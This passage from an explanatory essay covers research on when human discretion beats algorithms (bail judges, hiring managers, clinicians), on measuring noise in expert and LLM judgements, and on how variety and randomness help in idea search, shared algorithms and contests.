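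A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less by chance, they could extrapolate from the conduct of people whom lenient judges released but strict judges would have detained.

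The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to overrule it. The 10% who beat it were about as experienced as the rest but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. To find out what separated them, the researchers trained new algorithms to imitate the judges' decisions using only the information the original algorithm had. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithms that imitated them, as Goldberg's clinicians had. The stronger judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they were using relevant facts outside the algorithm's data. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones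 on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Ten per cent of 62 judges is only about six people, so *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the explanation for their success as suggestive. The finding about the average judge is better supported, and Angelova and colleagues published the same main results in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

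Other organisations could arrange a similar comparison deliberately. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, suggests randomly assigning advisers to students so that a trial can separate the effect of the advisers' discretion from that of the tool.

Hiring managers fared much like the bail judges. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was the main problem in these jobs, and the median worker stayed 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter.

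The researchers counted an exception whenever one of the 445 managers hired a lower-rated applicant while leaving a higher-rated one unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays about 6% shorter for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. Some higher-rated applicants were passed over at first but hired later, so the researchers could compare them more directly with the people managers had preferred. Applicants rated green stayed roughly 14% longer than those rated red who were hired before them. The difference between greens and preferred yellows was only 4%, too small to be sure of. Exceptions also brought no detectable gain in output per hour, so managers weren't trading longer stays for faster workers.

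Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants had turned the job down. They got the same result when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely. They also warn that managers' impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or in teams.

Kesavan and Kushwaha worked with a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, they report that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it on products whose sales were still growing. The reductions were on mature and declining products. The merchants probably did better on growing products because the tool had little sales history to use, while a merchant may have heard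 what garages were asking for.

The people who did worse in these averages may still have known something useful. The surgeon in the example has real information and still triples the error by overriding. A negative result in the field could mean that the overrides were pure noise, or that people had useful information but gave it four times its proper weight. An organisation should stop overrides that are pure noise, but when people have useful information, it should collect their opinions and feed them into the forecast.

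People also follow or override recommendations for reasons unrelated to what they know. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior then went back to normal, and defendant misconduct barely changed.

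Pride can have a similar effect. In an online experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to care how they came across followed an AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew it was right 85% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, which implies that the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

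### How long the advantage lasts

Much of the private information in these studies was private only because nobody had given it to the model. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that noted whether a defendant was homeless and whether court staff saw a threat to the community. The algorithm used neither fact. A newer system could read the whole report. It would then have the same written facts as the judges, though it wouldn't necessarily reproduce the best judges' skill.

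The radiologists in the X-ray experiment had only the same images as the algorithms, but they read some of them better. A better algorithm could erase that advantage. Alur and colleagues also describe a task in which people looked at photos of groups who had tried an escape room, where a team must solve a puzzle to get out, and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model was right 72% of the time and the best set of people 67%, yet the people's guesses still contained information the model lacked. The model worked from 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people in it, whereas current models can process the photo itself.

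An organisation can sometimes close the gap without any new data. Columbia Business School's *Dealing Data* describes a company that let its sales force adjust prices locally. Researchers estimated that profits could have been up to 27% higher if the company had instead used the information behind its list prices to set a separate price for each market.

Language models also change Meehl's example. The sociologist's equation had no way to use a broken leg, but a language model can use one mentioned in an email, because it can infer how a broken leg affects an evening's plans without data on other professors with broken legs. The expert's advantage then shrinks to what nobody has written down or what the model has no permission to read. New knowledge of this kind will always appear. A merchant who understands this year's growing product loses the advantage as sales data accumulate, and regains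 it only by understanding the next growing product early.

An expert may also keep an advantage over a model by judging the same facts better, as the radiologists did. How long that advantage lasts depends partly on how much work it takes to check a hunch. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so a system can try thousands of hunches, most of them poor, and keep the one that works. Its developers can also train it on the results of those checks. A research proposal has no comparable check, because someone has to judge which ideas deserve months of work before there are any results to learn from.

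Scoring a model by how often it agrees with experts about such proposals doesn't solve this problem, because a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Somebody would have to carry out both of two proposals to find out which was better.

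## The cost of inconsistent human judgement

The surgeon who forecast recovery times had useful private information but did worse than the model because the forecasts were so inconsistent. Noise in real organisations is often much larger than managers expect, partly because two people seldom judge the same case, so nobody sees how much they would disagree.

### How noise adds to error

For a set of judgements about the same case,

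mean squared error = bias² + noise variance + unavoidable error

Bias is the average error. Noise variance measures how widely the judgements scatter around their average. The unavoidable part of the error is luck, like the ε in the surgeon's example. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) compare bias and noise to faults in a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds too low is biased, while one that gives a different reading each time the same person steps on it is noisy.

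Pricing errors in opposite directions do not balance out across different customers. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the example of one underwriter who sets a premium at $9,500 and another who sets it at $16,700. Suppose the right premium is $13,100, halfway between. The quotes are unbiased on average, but each is wrong by $3,600. If two similar customers get one quote each, the insurer undercharges one and probably loses the other to a competitor. The errors would cancel only if both underwriters priced the same policy and the insurer charged the average.

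Reducing noise usually helps even when the average is wrong. Suppose the right premium is $12,100. The two quotes are $2,600 too low and $4,600 too high, so the mean squared error is about 14 million. If both underwriters had quoted the average, $13,100, it would be 1 million. Prospect's *Signal failure* calls this counterintuitive, because a wide spread of quotes probably includes the right one. But an insurer can't tell which quote that is when it issues the policy.

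The result depends on squaring the errors, which gives large errors disproportionate weight. If costs rose only in proportion to the error, and every underwriter was charging too much, agreeing on the average price would save nothing.

### Severity, pattern and occasion

In their 2021 book, also called *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise. Level noise is a difference in how severe people are overall. Pattern noise is a difference in how people weigh particular features of a case. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements from day to day. Level and pattern noise can both contribute to a disagreement between two judges.

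| | Sentence for a burglar | Sentence for a fraudster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Judge B | 6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

Judge B is two years harsher on average, which is level noise. Judge B is also harder on burglary than on fraud, while Judge A is harder on fraud, which is pattern noise. The two differences happen to cancel for the fraudster but add up for the burglar, whose sentence triples if the case goes to Judge B. The variance between the judges, averaged over the two cases, is 2, and level and pattern noise contribute 1 each.

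Judges can differ widely in the sentences they give. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a book summary by Sibony and Sunstein, describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Econlib quotes the book on a 1977 survey of 47 judges, whose recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from 30 days and a $100 fine to five years in prison.

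To measure occasion noise, researchers have to give the same person the same case twice. Kahneman and his co-authors report that when software developers estimated the time for a task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61. The evidence is weaker for a more famous example, in which parole judges seemed to grant fewer requests as a session wore on and more after a meal break. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites later work that attributes much of this pattern to the order of the cases.

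Level noise is the easiest kind to correct, since a manager who knows that one assessor's figures are consistently 20% high can adjust for it. Pattern noise is often the largest kind, according to the book, and it is harder to correct because one judge may understand burglary better than another.

### How to run a noise audit

An organisation can measure its noise without knowing any of the right answers. Kahneman and colleagues describe how they did this at two financial firms.

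1. Managers write a few realistic case files.
2. The people who do the job assess the same files independently, all on one day so that word doesn't spread. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about consistency.
3. For each pair of people, an analyst divides the difference between their figures by the average of the two. Assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so they score 50%.
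4. The analyst averages these scores over all pairs and compares the result with what executives predicted beforehand.

The executives predicted that judgements would differ by 5% to 10%, but the audits measured differences of 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. People with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

In the best-known audit, described in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, an insurance company's underwriters set premiums for the same invented customers. The cases were routine but expensive, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, as Kahneman explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The median difference between underwriters was 55%, the equivalent of one setting a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* adds that the company's claims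 adjusters differed by 43%, and that when 828 executives from various industries guessed how much expert judgements like these would differ, their median answer was 10%.

Everyone in an audit reads the same file, so private information about the customer can't explain the disagreement. In ordinary work, though, an underwriter might phone the customer or ask a colleague about a hard case, and an audit leaves out both. An audit also measures only disagreement, so it would find no problem if fifty underwriters all charged twice the right premium.

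### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) shows how much accuracy a person can lose through inconsistency. In the study, 29 clinicians had rated 861 patients as neurotic or psychotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that clinician's own ratings. The formulas used no information about the true diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted them better than the clinicians they modelled. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

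A formula applies the clinician's usual weights every time, whereas a clinician gets bored, tired or distracted. But it discards everything in the ratings that a weighted sum can't reproduce, including any valid judgement. Goldberg's equation for the gain in correlation with the truth has a term for each effect:

gain = *GR*ₑ(1 − *R*ₛ) − *C*√(1 − *R*ₑ²)√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₛ is how closely the formula reproduces the clinician's ratings, *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums. *C* is the correlation between what the formula leaves unexplained in the ratings and what the best weighted sum leaves unexplained in the diagnoses. It is above zero if the clinician recognises some real pattern that no weighted sum captures.

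For the typical clinician, using the formula removed noise, which added about 0.07, but it also removed some real skill, which subtracted a little under 0.05. The result was a net gain of about 0.03.

Goldberg's clinicians saw only the 11 scores. In a hospital, a formula of this kind would also discard private information. If analysts fitted one to the surgeon's forecasts using only medical records, it would recover *M* but drop *N* and everything the surgeon knew about *U*. It would be as accurate as the existing model, and so more accurate than the surgeon. A system trained on clinicians' decisions will also copy mistakes that most of them make, such as overrating the same symptom.

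In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes asked how much of the formulas' success came from the experts' weights. He compared those formulas with ones that gave each predictor a random weight in the sensible direction, and with ones that weighted every predictor equally. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
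|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, so the experts' skill was not in the weighting. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then judged the overall severity. Their overall judgements did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the features did.

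### Averaging, scoring and deciding before discussion

Averaging several experts also removes noise, and unlike a model of one expert, it keeps the private information they share. Suppose three surgeons all see *U*, and each adds independent noise with a variance of 3. The noise in their average forecast has a variance of 3/3 = 1. The best weight on the surgeons' average departure from the model is now 1/(1 + 1), or one half, instead of one quarter. The mean squared error falls to

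(1 − ½)² × 1 + (½)² × 1 = 0.5

| Surgeons | Noise variance of their average | Error of their average alone | Best weight on their departure | Error of best combination with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.25 |

Three surgeons by themselves are no more accurate than the model, but combining them with the model halves the error. Halving it again then takes six more surgeons.

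Goldberg found the same advantage from averaging. The average of all 29 clinicians' judgements correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula and 0.28 for the typical clinician. Fitting a formula to the average did not improve it further, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Averaging requires every expert to judge every case, so it makes most sense for a few expensive decisions.

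Averaging also depends on the experts making independent errors. If two of the surgeons adopt the forecast of whoever speaks first, the hospital pays for three opinions but gets only one independent forecast, and the error goes back up to 0.75. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony and Kahneman therefore recommend that people record their judgements before they meet. This costs almost nothing and turns an ordinary case conference into a small noise audit.

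Structured scoring asks a person to rate separate aspects of a case before reaching an overall view. One person can do it, so it costs less than averaging several people's judgements. Sibony also suggests asking which of two employees is better at something instead of rating each from one to five, because a generous manager and a strict one may still rank people the same way. The most structured version of this approach is a rule that adds up six to eight obviously relevant facts with equal weights. Kahneman and colleagues say such a rule is often about as accurate as a statistical model.

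Scoring can also show people what they are disagreeing about. Dawes recounts a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over whether the police should adopt hollow-point bullets. Each side brought ballistics experts to defend or attack a particular bullet. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, had experts rate the available bullets on each aim, and weighted the aims equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the one in use, and the city adopted it.

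Like a model of the judge, a scoring form leaves out whatever its designers did not think to ask about. Averaging judgements is better when experts notice things the form omits.

### Discretion in unusual cases

Discretion can be unfair when places are limited, though many people think fair treatment requires it because a rule can't anticipate every circumstance. Dawes once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. He argued that an interview would not have shown what she was like either. He added that if a department admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score whose talents nobody investigated. This second argument is weaker in medicine or sentencing, where an exception for one person usually takes nothing from another.

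Discretion is unfair when the outcome depends on who happens to handle the case. Kahneman told UBS that it is unfair for a customer's premium to depend on which underwriter sets it.

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation without saying how to decide what is unwanted. A judge who is more lenient than the rest may be the one who is right. The economist Arnold Kling adds in Econlib that tight rules may drive away the open-minded people the book advises organisations to recruit.

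A noise audit that includes an unusual case can show whether judges use discretion consistently. If nearly all of them spot the unusual feature and depart from the normal sentence, the court could write the exception into its guidelines. If only two in ten do, a defendant's chance of mercy depends on which judge is assigned. The audit can't show what a judge would have learned by asking the defendant another question.

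### Noise in AI judgements

Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that algorithms eliminate noise, because a machine gives the same judgement as long as the algorithm stays the same. That is true of a fixed formula, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Its answers can vary a little even when the temperature, the number that controls how random the choice is, is set to 0.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. Their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average. The median rate was only 4% to 6%, but each model flipped more than 20% of the time on 8 questions, and the highest rate was 56%.

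Newer models are often steadier. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash changed between 0% and 10% of its labels for legal documents when researchers repeated the exact request. Labels and verdicts tend to change in close cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model that gives a probability for each verdict changed about 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers over five passes. Every change was on an item with an average probability close to 50%.

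Rewording a case can change models' answers much more often than repeating it. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models a series of moral dilemmas at temperature 0. The models changed 1.4% to 8.3% of their answers when the wording stayed the same, but 31% to 43% when the same dilemma came with a different story. But *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional details barely affected models' decisions on loans, medical triage and academic appeals. The results may differ because a loan application can largely be settled by explicit rules that conflicts of values lack.

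*Generative Gap Filling* found that, on one set of questions about how to interpret legal language, people disagreed with each other much more than models did, even models from different families. The models' agreement is only an advantage if they are right, since they may all make the same error.

A single model can also be consistently wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label in all 12 responses for 25 of 30 legal items, but 4 of those 25 labels were wrong. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), two models scored the same passages five times. Claude Opus 5's scores varied by about 0.7 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 usually repeated its score exactly because it kept giving zero.

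Organisations can audit an AI system much more cheaply than they can audit a team of underwriters, because the system can judge the same case 50 times with no memory of previous attempts. The audit should include reworded cases as well as repeated ones. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a model can become steadier on repeated requests while becoming more sensitive to wording. A majority vote over repeated answers reduces random variation, but would not have corrected any of Gemini's four repeated errors.

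## When variety and unpredictability help

Noise does harm when an organisation acts on every judgement, as an insurer does with every quote. Variation can be useful in a search, where someone compares many attempts and keeps only the best, and in a contest, where being predictable helps the opponent.

### Keeping the best of many ideas

A company looking for a new product may collect a hundred ideas and develop one. The bad ideas do little damage because the company discards them, so success depends on the best idea rather than the average one. If the ideas are independent and their quality follows a bell curve, the best of *n* ideas has an expected quality of

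mean + spread × *e*ₙ

The spread is the standard deviation of quality. The factor *e*ₙ is 0 for a single idea and grows with *n*, but more and more slowly. It is 1.03 for four ideas, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Suppose people's ideas have a mean quality of 0 and a spread of 1, while an AI's ideas have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The AI's typical idea is better, but people have more ideas that are either very bad or very good.

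| Ideas from each side | Best human idea | Best AI idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.75 |

The AI's best idea beats the best human one if each side contributes up to three ideas, but the best human idea is better from four on. AI ideas cost much less, though, so the company can collect more of them. It would need about 33 AI ideas to match the best of ten human ones. Matching the best of a hundred would take about 20,000, and someone would then have to find the best among them.

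The best idea is often hard to identify. If the company's ratings correlate with true quality at *r*, the gain from choosing the top-rated idea shrinks to *r* × spread × *e*ₙ. With a correlation of 0.5, people don't overtake the AI until each side contributes 28 ideas. A company that can't recognise its best ideas gains little from variety and should care more about their average quality.

The gain also shrinks when ideas resemble each other. Ideas from one brainstorming session may all share a theme, and if customers dislike the theme, they all fail. If every pair of ideas has a correlation of ρ in quality, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the company gets the shared part whichever idea it picks. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten human ideas has an expected quality of 1.09 instead of 1.54, about the same as the best of four or five independent ideas.

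### Brainstorming with AI

In a real comparison, GPT-4's product ideas were better on average than MBA students' ideas and just as varied in quality. For *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) took 200 ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021 for products costing college students no more than $50. They asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, for 200 more, then asked college-age Americans how likely they were to buy each product. The average rating was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's, and 49% for GPT-4's when the researchers first showed it six successful ideas from earlier classes. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas.

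GPT-4's ideas were much more alike in subject, however. The researchers represented each idea's meaning as a list of numbers and scored how similar each pair was, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.22 for the students' ideas and just over 0.4 for GPT-4's. The similarity didn't hurt GPT-4's best ideas because products on the same subject can differ greatly in appeal. People also tended to be less willing to buy a student's idea the more it differed from the nearest AI idea. But a company that wants several different products still needs ideas on varied subjects, and shoppers may underrate a product unlike anything they know.

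Much of the sameness comes from how people use the models. Terwiesch and colleagues scored diversity as one minus similarity, and the students' ideas scored 0.773. Pooling ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763. Giving GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised its score from 0.679 to 0.757. Telling it to make each idea bolder lowered the score to 0.575, partly because it kept adding scents to products. Asking for one idea in each of many separate sessions scored only 0.452, probably because a new session has no record of earlier suggestions.

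The same applies when AI helps people write. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers received plot ideas a model had generated from identical prompts. Each idea was new to the writer who received it, but all the writers received similar ideas, so their stories became more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with plot ideas from a range of AI personas, and these ideas varied enough to keep the stories diverse.

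AI can add variety to a group whose ideas are too similar. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants saw earlier participants' ideas before offering their own, which drew the group towards the same few ideas. Mixing ChatGPT's ideas into the examples partly reversed this, making the participants' ideas more diverse but no more creative.

Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that AI can increase novelty while reducing diversity. AI describes different fields in a standardised language, which makes their ideas easier to combine. For example, a team working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that an AI-designed compound shares a component with an AI-designed cancer drug. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will fall at first, and that new combinations will follow only if people treat AI output as raw material rather than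 a finished answer. The argument is theoretical and its examples are invented, whereas several experiments have measured the loss of diversity.

### Groups of people and groups of models

Variety also helps when a group averages its members' predictions, because independent errors partly cancel, as with the three surgeons. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, tested this with 73 social scientists and 25 language models. Both groups predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its share of female authors, go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality. Some questions covered single features, and others covered pairs that matter in combination. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the data, and 0 is the score expected from guessing.

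| Prediction | Average scientist | Average model | All scientists combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

On single features, the average model was at least as good as the average scientist, but the scientists gained more from combining their predictions. Combined, they clearly outperformed the models on race, though their lead on gender could be due to chance. The lead persisted when the researchers compared groups of equal size. Variety can make up for a small gap in individual accuracy, but on pairs of features for race the gap was too large, and all 73 scientists combined still scored lower than the average model did alone.

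The scientists and models also wrote theories to explain their predictions. The scientists' theories differed from one another in meaning more than twice as much as the models' theories did. Raters who didn't know who had written each theory preferred the models' theories, which were more elaborate. But more elaborate theories didn't come with better predictions, so a panel that picked theories by reading them might reward elaborateness rather than accuracy.

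A word game shows more directly how variety helps a search. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to find a hidden word, such as "satellite", and each guess was scored on how close it was in meaning. Every game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess so far. Some games had one person throughout, and others had a different person in each round. The rest used only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or a mixture of people and Gemini.

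People playing alone made the most varied guesses, with a lexical diversity (the share of different words in a game) of 0.86, compared with 0.58 in mixed games and 0.37 in games with only AI. Mixed groups performed best, with an average top score per round of 87.8, and AI groups performed worst, with 65.3. People playing alone made more varied guesses than people who took turns but did worse, because variety is wasteful when nobody builds on what others have found.

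Gemini nearly always guessed words close to the best one so far, even when that word scored badly. People tried more distant words when the best guess was poor and closer ones when it was good. Making Gemini's output more random gave slightly more varied guesses but no better scores. People therefore contributed a sense of when to abandon a line of search, which randomness alone doesn't provide. Groups that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8, so adding another model provided some of what was missing. The human groups caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds, so in this game AI mainly made the search faster. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model from 2025, and a current model might be better at looking elsewhere when its guesses score badly.

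### When everyone uses the same algorithm

A group loses variety when all its members consult the same source. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied 52,000 players on Lichess, a chess site where anyone can have an AI analyse their games. They compared the variety of opening moves just before and just after each of 42 site updates. Updates to the AI analysis tool reduced variety relative to other updates, though the researchers identified them by a rough test, whether the update notes contained the word "analysis". Once the researchers allowed for motivated players using the tool more, they found no average improvement in play, which counts against the explanation that players were simply dropping bad openings.

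*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) uses a mathematical model to explain why people may accept this loss. In the model, people with ordinary tastes accept the AI's default output because changing it isn't worth the effort. People with more unusual tastes put in some effort, but still end up closer to the default than they would by working alone. People with the most unusual tastes don't use AI. If developers train each new AI on what everyone produces, the default becomes narrower each time, and the people who don't use AI supply much of the remaining variety.

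The concern is greater when institutions use the same algorithm to make decisions about people, a practice critics call algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that critics have exaggerated the danger. Raghavan had earlier helped write one of the papers that warned of it.

The best-known objection, from Kathleen Creel and others, is that every employer will reject an applicant whom the shared algorithm ranks low. Hedden and Raghavan reply that employers still have the same number of jobs to fill, so sharing an algorithm can change who misses out but not how many people do. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. If the firms share one randomly chosen ranking, each applicant has a one in three chance of coming last and getting no job. If each firm has its own random ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings,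 and any given applicant goes without a job in 12 of them, again one in three.

This reply works for jobs because a firm that rejects one person hires another. It doesn't work where nothing limits the number of rejections. If every bank used the same fraud check, a customer it wrongly flagged might be unable to open an account anywhere, and nobody else would get an account as a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people in a case like film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice for future work. In medicine, a second opinion from the same model could repeat the first one's mistake.

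An earlier paper by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg describes two firms that can each hire using their own algorithm or a slightly more accurate shared one. Each firm does better by switching to the shared algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both switch, they can hire worse people overall, because their two separate algorithms together contained more information than the shared one.

Hedden and Raghavan propose building the shared algorithm out of the separate ones. In their simulation of firms choosing from 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people, firms that kept separate estimates came a close second, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. But averaging requires people to keep producing separate estimates, and they admit that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

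The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns exploration, meaning trying options that don't yet look best. Suppose five retailers choose between two suppliers and always buy from the one with the better record. Each record has a 20% chance of starting with so much bad luck for the better supplier that retailers using it never order from that supplier again. If all five share one record, the chance that they all abandon the better supplier is 20%. If they keep separate records and the luck is independent, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Hedden and Raghavan similarly prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than a single group to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

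A shared system can avoid this trap by deliberately trying less proven options, as Google and Netflix do with their rankings. Hiring also forces some exploration, because firms can't all hire the same person. In simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms still beat an ordinary shared one, but a shared system that started with everyone's information had the smallest losses. The case for separate algorithms is therefore strongest where nobody pools information or has a reason to experiment.

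### Contests and human randomness

Variety helps in a search by producing more chances of success, and in a contest by leaving an opponent nothing to exploit. The simplest example of such a contest is matching pennies, which *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) uses to study randomness. Alice and Bob each show one side of a penny at the same time. Alice wins Bob's penny if the sides match, and Bob wins hers if they differ.

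Suppose Bob shows heads 60% of the time and Alice knows it. She always shows heads, winning 60% of rounds and losing 40%, so Bob loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round on average. If Bob tosses his coin instead, Alice can't gain an advantage. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities, as Bob does by tossing his coin, is called a mixed strategy.

Showing heads half the time isn't enough. If Bob strictly alternates, Alice can win every round once she notices. If he switches sides 60% of the time, he again loses 0.2 a round, even though heads and tails come up equally often.

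People tend to make this second kind of mistake. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) analyses 21,975 short strings of imaginary coin flips from 167 people, who were told they would be paid only if a computer couldn't confidently identify their flips as human. In two of the theories it tests, people switch too often, as if each head used up some of the heads available. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) reports that people leave fewer patterns when a game rewards them for being unpredictable. It describes a coin-matching game against a simple program, which uses at most a player's last three choices and predicts the next from what that player usually did after the same sequence. In 1953, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a "mind-reading machine" for matching pennies.

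Models can now predict many other kinds of choice. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on people whose choices it hadn't seen. On a typical choice, it gave about a 64% probability to what the person did, compared with about 57% for models psychologists had designed for those particular experiments. It beat those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in types of task missing from its training data, including logical reasoning.

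*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well but questions what this shows about how people think. For an opponent, though, accurate prediction is enough. Most people in these experiments had no reason to hide their next move, so someone trying to hide theirs would probably be harder to predict. But human unpredictability depends on what the opponent's model can detect, and models are improving, whereas even the best model can't predict a fair coin better than chance.

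### Random inspections and patrols

Inspectors face the same problem as Bob. Suppose a trader gains 1 by cheating for a day but loses 9 if an inspector comes that day. With a 10% chance of inspection, independent each day, the trader's expected gain from cheating is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0

Cheating no longer pays on average, and at any higher rate it loses money. In general, the rate has to be at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 1/(1 + 9).

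Now suppose the inspector comes every tenth day and the trader knows the schedule. The number of inspections is the same, but the trader can cheat on the other nine days and gain 9 without risk. An inspector who picks days by instinct may also be predictable, for example by never coming two days in a row because that wouldn't feel random. The trader can then cheat safely on the day after each inspection.

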